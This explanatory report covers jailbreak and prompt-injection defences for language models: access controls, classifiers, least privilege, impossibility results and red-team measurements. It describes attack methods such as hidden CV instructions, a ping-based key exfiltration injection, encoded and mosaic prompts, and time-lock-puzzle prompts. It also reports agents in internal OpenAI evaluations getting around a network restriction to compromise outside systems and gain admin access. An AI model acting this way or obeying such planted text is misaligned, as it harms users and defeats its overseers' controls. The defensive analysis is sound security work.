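# Secure architecture and design practices for language models: access controls, encryption and secure coding against jailbreaks

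## What is a jailbreak, and where can security measures act?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs, but also to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The user may wrap the request in a role-play, write it in a cipher or a little-used language, or approach it in small steps over a long conversation. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a whole class of harmful requests, and many people can use it once somebody shares it.

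*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Malla study, which found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. These services ran either on commercial models, using jailbreak prompts, or on models without refusals.

Developers respond with safeguards, meaning any measure that blocks, limits or detects misuse. Some safeguards work on the content of a conversation, either by training the model to refuse or by screening inputs and outputs. Others come from ordinary computer security, such as login controls, encryption, narrow permissions and careful coding. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security firm NCC Group, reports that the firm's testers regularly find application developers confusing content filtering with secure design, and that this confusion leads to serious vulnerabilities.

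### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different attack that often uses similar wording. A third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

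The simplest way to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection is by who is attacking. A jailbreak comes from the user and usually puts other people at risk, while a prompt injection comes from someone whose text the model reads, and the user is often the victim. The US standards body NIST (2025) makes much the same distinction, classing a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user on the restrictions placed on the model's output, and indirect prompt injection as an attack by a third party. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise calls an attack "direct" when the user submits the malicious prompt.

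Usage of "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" has never quite settled. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accepts that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its target, which is the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, which is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Under these definitions, a customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out an injection, because the bot has broken only the shop's rule.

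For choosing a defence, it seems more useful to ask who the attacker is. An identity check may keep out a malicious user, but it doesn't stop a stranger from sending an email that an honest user's assistant opens. Zhou and colleagues point out that research on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user, while research on prompt injection assumes a benign user and a malicious third party, so a good result under one assumption may not hold under the other. Attackers can also combine the two methods. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes injection as the first step, in which planted text reaches the model, and jailbreaking as the next, in which wording in that text gets the model past its refusals.

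### The path of one request

An employee might ask a company's assistant to read a supplier's email and draft a reply. The company built the assistant on a commercial model that it reaches over the internet.

The employee signs in with an account. The assistant's software holds a key, a secret string that identifies the company to the model's provider, so the provider can often tell which company is calling but has little idea which person is typing. The request goes to the provider's gateway, which checks the key, limits how much a customer may send, applies content policies and meters usage for billing.

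Software fills in a prompt template, which joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the employee's message, the supplier's email, the earlier conversation and any results from other programs into one long piece of text. In a company's own application, this happens before the request reaches the gateway, but in a provider's own chat product it can happen after the request passes the gateway.

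An input classifier, a smaller model that judges whether content is harmful and blocks it if so, may then screen that text. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for one kind of harm. The text next goes to the main model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. An output classifier then checks the answer, in some systems while it is still being generated. Anthropic's classifiers can block a request before any output or midstream, and its billing rules differ for the two cases. The conversation can continue after a block. When a classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less able to help a malicious user with biology.

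If the assistant can use tools, its answer may contain a request to run one, for instance to search a calendar or send the reply. The model only writes the name of a function and the values to give it, and ordinary software reads this and runs the function. The result goes back into the prompt and the cycle repeats. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

Logs record what happened at each stage, so staff and automated monitors can review them afterwards, close accounts and fix weaknesses. OpenAI counts this offline detection as one layer of its safety approach, alongside trained refusals and classifiers. Anthropic lists offline monitoring with classifiers, safety training and access controls.

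The provider controls the gateway and the model on this path, while the application's developer controls the template and usually the tools. Zhou and colleagues compared 50 defences for model services against jailbreaks and other attacks, and found that customers or application developers can adopt 20 of them on their own. The other 30, including every cryptographic and hardware measure, require the provider to act.

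### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

SQL injection is an earlier version of this problem. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as the one for a name, and a carelessly written site passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they write the command in advance with a gap for the name and the software sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a value, not a command. Processors use a similar separation for memory. An operating system can mark a region as writable or executable but not both, which stops an attacker from writing data there and running it as a program.

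A language model has no separate slot for untrusted data. It receives the system prompt, the employee's message and the supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with, and runs the same computation over all of them. Zhou and colleagues divide a model service along five trust boundaries, the lines where parties that should not trust each other meet. They find that only the boundary inside the prompt has no enforcement point in current models. Developers can put tags around untrusted text and train a model to give the system prompt priority. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

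David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way good practice eliminates SQL injection. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for language models he recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and looking for another technology where the remaining risk is too high.

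Strict separation of instructions and data would also limit what agents can do. An agent that has to use an unfamiliar program learns how from the program's documentation, so it must follow instructions it finds in data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

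Jailbreaks would remain a problem even with perfect separation, because a jailbreaker's message arrives through the channel where users are entitled to give instructions. The system must check whether the developer permits that particular instruction. A database administrator can state exactly which accounts may read which table, but a rule against harmful help is harder to specify, because a question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that words such as "harmful" and "sensitive" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. In practice, the model or a classifier makes the judgement, each with its own error rate.

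### Four places to act

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out of a system, from system safeguards, which stop people who do have access from obtaining harmful behaviour. Maintenance safeguards keep both working as new jailbreaks appear. The scheme excludes protection against theft of the model. This report adds theft and splits system safeguards into those that change the model and those that change its surroundings, which gives four things that a security measure can change.

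A provider can control who queries the model through accounts, identity checks, usage limits and bans. It can also offer trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

A security measure can also change what the model is able to do. Refusal training teaches the model to withhold a dangerous ability but leaves the ability in place, so a jailbreak can still access it. Developers can instead try to keep the ability from forming by removing the relevant material from the training data. NIST notes that this may make the model worse at general tasks and at recognising harmful content.

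Designers can limit what the output reaches. An output classifier checks the model's text before the reader sees it, and permissions restrict the model's access to tools.

Finally, an attacker may get the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model on private hardware, with no account, gateway, classifier or log. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) until the refusals disappear. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service gives customers some of this ability without releasing the weights.

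How much a measure helps depends heavily on whether the harm comes from text alone or from an action. If a user wants instructions for making a toxin, restricting the model's tools does not help, because the answer itself is harmful. The same is true of malicious code that the user copies out and runs elsewhere. An action has to pass through other software before it affects anything, and that software can block it, so even a thoroughly compromised model might do little damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accordingly does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if the system blocks it before execution.

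Content screening has the opposite weakness, because a harmful action can look ordinary as text. In one of the paper's case studies, a prompt hidden in a code file instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them out through ping, a routine command for testing network connections. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for ping.

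| What the measure changes | Examples | Effect on harm by text | Effect on harm by action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Identity checks, usage limits, bans | Keeps out some malicious users | The same, but no help against planted instructions |
| What the model is able to do | Refusal training, filtered training data | Reduces it directly | Reduces it where the action needs the withheld ability |
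| What the output can reach | Output classifiers, tool permissions | Only classifiers help | Permissions help most |
| Whether an attacker gets the weights | Encryption, secured servers | Keeps the provider's other measures in force | Keeps the provider's other measures in force |

### Principles from computer security

Attempts to build these measures often reuse four older ideas. The first is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. Android applies it by stopping one app from directly opening another app's files. Similarly, an assistant that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to delete them. For language models, NCC Group adds that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text in its prompt. If it has read public product reviews, it should have only the permissions the application would give a reviewer.

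A reference monitor is a component that checks every requested action against a policy and cannot be bypassed. For example, when any program on a shared computer tries to open a file, the operating system compares the file's permissions with the account the program runs under. Preventing bypass is hard. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents could not connect to the internet directly but could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents used that service to make outside connections, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this partly to incomplete mediation, since requests that went through the package service escaped the check.

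The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On a laptop it includes the operating system, where a fault may expose every file, but not a game, where a fault should affect only the game. Many computers therefore check at start-up that nobody has altered the operating system. Engineers try to keep the trusted base small and predictable, but a language model is neither. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor which correctly denies access 99% of the time still lets an attacker through the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. A real attacker also learns from failures. Designers can move the model out of the trusted base for harmful actions by letting fixed rules decide what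 runs, but they mostly cannot do this for harmful text, because recognising it takes a trained model.

Defence in depth combines several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. A web browser confines the code on a page, and the operating system separately limits which files the browser can touch, so a malicious page has to defeat both to reach a user's documents. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Two filters that each miss one attack in a hundred would together miss one in ten thousand if their errors were unrelated. NIST warns that classifiers may share failures with the models they monitor, in which case more attacks would get past both. Identity checks and tool permissions do not interpret the prompt, so wording that gets past both a model and its classifier has no effect on them.

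## Can a model be made impossible to jailbreak?

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led to the suspension of a leading model for almost three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was offered only to a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the US government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

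The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work but none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

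Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

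Outside opinion was divided, mostly over the government's motives. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown suspects retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. She cites Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Moussouris called the response "way out of line" with what the Amazon report contained and argued that defenders need this kind of help from models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, denied any link to the earlier dispute and said the aim was to keep people away from a "cyber weapon".

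The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. An order based on a single bypass seems to imply that guardrails must be impossible to bypass. Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It also holds that making any AI model fully robust is probably impossible.

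### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request or answer, and the provider blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold can block every harmful request and allow every harmless one. This overlap is large in computer security, because maintainers and attackers both look for flaws in programs.

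Anthropic wants its classifiers to block cybersecurity requests that are clearly dangerous, such as building a chain of exploits, and ones that are ambiguous, such as finding vulnerabilities. It also sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly more innocent than it is will then usually get the user help with something in that band, but not the exploit chain. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

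Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous requests. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. But it also gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, so its argument that the Amazon result was harmless depends heavily on the comparison with weaker models.

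OpenAI has accepted a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the model's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models. The safeguards also get in the way of harmless users, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no shared scale for deciding how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its June 2026 outline proposes four criteria.

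- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth measures how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is high if the technique works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.
- Discoverability is high if the technique is already circulating online, and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

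The Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, since Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. A jailbreak's scores can also change even if the technique doesn't, because publication makes it easier to discover and its capability gain shrinks as other models become more capable. The outline gave no weights or cut-offs, so two people could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

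### What a filter cannot decide

Theoretical work gives some support to the view that full robustness is impossible. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies "semantic censorship", in which a filter allows or blocks a text according to its meaning. A list of banned words would be syntactic censorship, which is easy to enforce but also to evade.

Their first argument applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. By this theorem, no filter can correctly decide from the text of every program whether the program's behaviour is permitted, unless every possible behaviour is permitted or none is. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and erases the disk only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always tell whether such a program is harmful could also tell whether any given calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no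 procedure can do that. Language models read and write programs, so no filter on their inputs or outputs can judge all of those programs correctly.

Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real machines. But they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is still hard in practice. The theorem also allows a filter that never lets a harmful program through, but such a filter would block every program it could not show to be harmless, including many useful ones. Anthropic's safety margin is a much milder version of this approach.

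Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. A user might ask the model to encode its answer, and an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the reader can decode it. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the set that the filter permits. If P contains some texts but not all, a code can map a group of forbidden texts one-to-one onto a group of permitted ones. Any output in the permitted group might then be an encoded forbidden text. A filter that does not know the user's code must therefore permit nothing or everything, so P is either empty or all of Σⁿ.

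This proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and that the filter sees only the output. Models in 2023 often failed at such encodings, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to help. In more recent tests, disguising the answer still made the model less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

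The assumption that the filter sees only the model's answer is easier to avoid. The model has to learn the code from somewhere, usually the prompt, so a filter that reads the prompt and answer together has more information to use. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their output theorem does not cover such filters, and they do not consider methods that examine a model's internal computations.

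Their third argument concerns what they call mosaic prompts, in which a user combines harmless answers into something harmful. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, but many of its components are ordinary functions that a user could request in separate conversations. A filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives the whole program. Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets a user extract any text, one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 queries.

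A mosaic attack requires the user to know how the pieces fit together. A competent programmer would know this for ransomware. Someone who could divide a weapon design into innocent questions would already understand much of the design, so the model would add less. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case. Providers can also consider more than one conversation at a time, and OpenAI reports improving how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations.

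Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat censorship as a security problem and manage it with access controls and user monitoring, because better classifiers alone will not give guarantees. They describe one filter that could give a guarantee, which permits only input-output combinations that someone has approved in advance. The model would then work as a large lookup table, and checking all the combinations could require an unreasonable amount of resources.

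### Filters weaker than the model

A provider wants its classifier to use much less compute than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit that difference. Its main theorem is that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

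The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker picks two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut, by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Cryptographers believe that anyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra processors do not help.

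The attacker chooses t so that the model, but not the filter, has time to solve the puzzle. The attacker then encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the solution. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A text-generating program uses random digits to help pick each word, so the attacker supplies these digits and gets a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

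The theorem needs four conditions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, the innocent prompts must vary enough to hide the digits in, and the filter must be much faster than the model and unable to read the model's internals while in use. The first three are plausible for many commercial systems, but the fourth does not always hold, because some classifiers do read the internals. The theorem's weak point is its target model, which the proof constructs to carry out this decoding and which Ball and colleagues concede is contrived. The theorem shows that there are possible models no fast prompt filter can guard, but it leaves open whether a filter could guard a particular model, such as Fable 5.

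Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. Ball and colleagues also prove two variants of their result that hold even against much slower filters, if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public encryption key. Both variants assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, which is closer to a backdoor than to a jailbreak.

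Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For every model there is another model, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden inside it. They point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem seems more relevant to a business plan with a concealed discriminatory effect, one of their examples, than to a weapon recipe in plain words. An attacker who hides a request from the prompt filter would still have to get the answer past the output filter.

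These theorems rule out a general guarantee for filters that treat the model as a black box, but they don't seem to fully support the paper's broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe.

### Do the assumptions survive the results of autumn 2026?

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for a formula with n variables, where c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so the time is still nearly exponential. *Another Step Towards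 Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

None of the theorems on filtering assumes this hypothesis. The three arguments of Glukhov and colleagues don't depend on unproved claims about hard problems, so a faster algorithm can't invalidate them. Ball and colleagues do rely on such claims, since their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and the variants assume one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, or public-key encryption.

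These could still fail. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. One-way functions and public-key encryption could not exist, and there would be a fast way to factor n and take the puzzle-maker's shortcut. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A large quantum computer would also break the earlier puzzle, but cryptographers have built others on the learning with errors problem, which may resist quantum attack.

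Kanno's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?") discusses a preprint of 24 November 2026 with a deterministic, subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms. That problem underlies ECDSA, a widely used digital signature scheme, but the puzzle uses a different problem, repeated squaring. Subexponential methods for factoring have existed for decades, and cryptographers have coped by using larger numbers. The assumptions of Ball and colleagues therefore still seem to be widely believed but unproved, as they were in 2025.

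### How much work a jailbreak takes

A theorem about all inputs proves only that some input defeats the filter. Providers still have to measure how many hours an attacker needs to find that input, how useful the answer will be, and how many harmless users the filter will block.

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of its system. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" defining permitted and forbidden content, used it to generate artificial training examples, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation.

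Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, then looked for weaknesses in it. Some attackers got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless text. Others had the model answer in metaphors or substitute names, so the output looked harmless on its own. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which rereads the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing.

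This classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To save money, the team added a first stage that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations (the numbers it produces as it processes each token) and converts that sum into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so for a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

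During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and classifier agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, so the classifier was more likely to catch what the probe had missed. Both stages use information that the theorems assume a filter lacks. The exchange classifier processes the prompt as well as the answer, and the probe uses the model's internals. This extra information does not stop a mosaic attack spread over several conversations.

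To test each version, Anthropic paid outside testers to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as one from a model without safeguards. A technique that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

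| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

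Testers found four techniques that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, after 27 hours on average. They found one such technique against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the two later systems. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. The final system's classifiers also ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking anyone, and would have refused 0.05% of requests.

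The classifiers clearly came to need less compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming attempts are independent, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The rounds also differed in the Claude models being guarded, the payments and the questions.

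A count of zero in such a programme also depends on who was searching for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. More generally, attackers who can study a defence and adapt to it have tended to get past it, even if it worked before.

### What happens when a layer is missing

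OpenAI instead reports the share of a collection of jailbreak attempts that a model refuses. On its cybersecurity collection, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods and says that the improvement extends to longer sequences of actions. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, which other layers had to stop.

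Such gains do not always carry over to the next model. OpenAI published the safety report for the following release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's disclosure in the report that resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development. OpenAI responded by adjusting where both models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz thinks partly mitigated the problem.

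An outside test shows how such a loss can go unnoticed in a complete system. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI supplied some versions with the full production set, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and one with neither those classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. The safeguards mattered because the version without classifiers scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6%.

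One benchmark tests whether the model will help evade DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. All versions with production safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers off, the first version that SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% under the same conditions. That first version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, and SecureBio warns that a user could apply such help to a harmful sequence.

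SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI supplied an updated version on 6 November, which refused every request with the classifiers off. A test of the complete product would have given 100% both before and after the update, although at first nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers. A jailbreak that defeated the classifiers, or a trusted customer for whom OpenAI had turned them off, would have met almost no resistance from the original model. The updated model's score covers a fixed set of requests, so it does not show how long a determined attacker would need to get the model to comply.

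## Does controlling who may use a model keep jailbreakers out?

A provider that turns off classifiers for a trusted customer relies on that customer deserving the trust and on nobody else getting their login. Access controls also matter for ordinary accounts, because anyone searching for a jailbreak needs an account to test attempts. Providers control access with much the same tools as banks and email services.

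Authentication establishes which account a request comes from. People log in with a password or a passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a device, while programs send a secret API key. These credentials show only that the sender has them, so some providers add an identity check that ties the account to a real person. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to *Free tokens for sale* by Okta, which sells login software.

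Authorisation controls what an account may do, such as which models it can call and whether it gets looser safeguards. Rate limits cap how many requests it can send in a given time. Logs help staff identify linked accounts so that the provider can close all of them.

Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sets a goal that depends on these controls: to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that Anthropic can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

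### How closing accounts slows an attacker

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p and gets the account closed with probability d, independently. An attempt counts as a success even if the provider closes the account straight afterwards. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) neither happens, and the attacker can try again from the same position. The chance that the account succeeds before it closes is therefore

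p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p[(1 − p)(1 − d)]² + … = p / (p + d − pd).

If p is 0.01 and d is 0.2, this comes to 0.01/0.208, or about 5%. The account lasts about five attempts on average. Without closures, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed.

An attacker with 20 fresh accounts has a 1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one successful jailbreak, roughly the same as with 100 attempts from a single account that is never closed. With 61 accounts, the chance reaches 95%. Raising the detection rate d to 0.5 cuts the chance for 20 accounts to 33%, but the attacker can make up for this by getting more accounts.

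The attacker needs about 21 accounts on average, which is a trivial expense if a replacement costs a dollar. If every account requires a different person to show a passport to a camera, the attacker has to find about 21 willing people.

These numbers are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent. A provider that notices two accounts sharing a payment card can close both at once. The attacker also learns, so p tends to rise. Once somebody has found and shared a universal jailbreak, p may be close to 1, and an attacker with a new account will probably succeed on the first attempt whatever d is. Closing accounts therefore slows the search for a jailbreak much better than it stops people from using a known one.

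Rate limits matter when detection takes time, although they do not appear in the formula. If reviewers need a day to spot abuse, an account limited to five attempts a day has about a 5% chance of succeeding before they act, while an account allowed 100 attempts has a 63% chance. But a limit of five requests a day would make a model useless for most work, and an agent may send hundreds of requests during one legitimate task. A provider could instead limit how many blocked requests an account may make.

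### How cheap is a replacement account?

Organised sellers can replace closed accounts cheaply. Okta describes Poison Claude, a service that sells access to Anthropic's models for 5–15% of the official price. Its operators say on their website that they pool accounts carrying promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. Each new account gives them credit to sell, so a closure costs them little more than the unused credit. An exposed status page showed 881 users. A jailbreaker can buy this access too, though many of the users may just want the low price.

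Larger operations hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that the company attributes to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. One pool had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, created with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operators wanted Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models, a practice called distillation. But at the probabilities given above, a jailbreaker with 5,000 accounts would be practically certain to succeed.

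Other attackers use someone else's account. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and included dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. An identity check at sign-up does not stop these attackers, because the account's real owner has already passed it.

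Resellers also let people use a model without dealing with its provider. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, examines Kriminal, a service that advertises AI without guardrails. Its paid plans start at $12.99 a month for about 200 messages, and customers pay in cryptocurrency without an identity check. The website's code shows that Kriminal runs mainly on xAI's model Grok and adds a jailbreak prompt to customers' requests. Kriminal also offers Claude, but the code does not show how it gets access.

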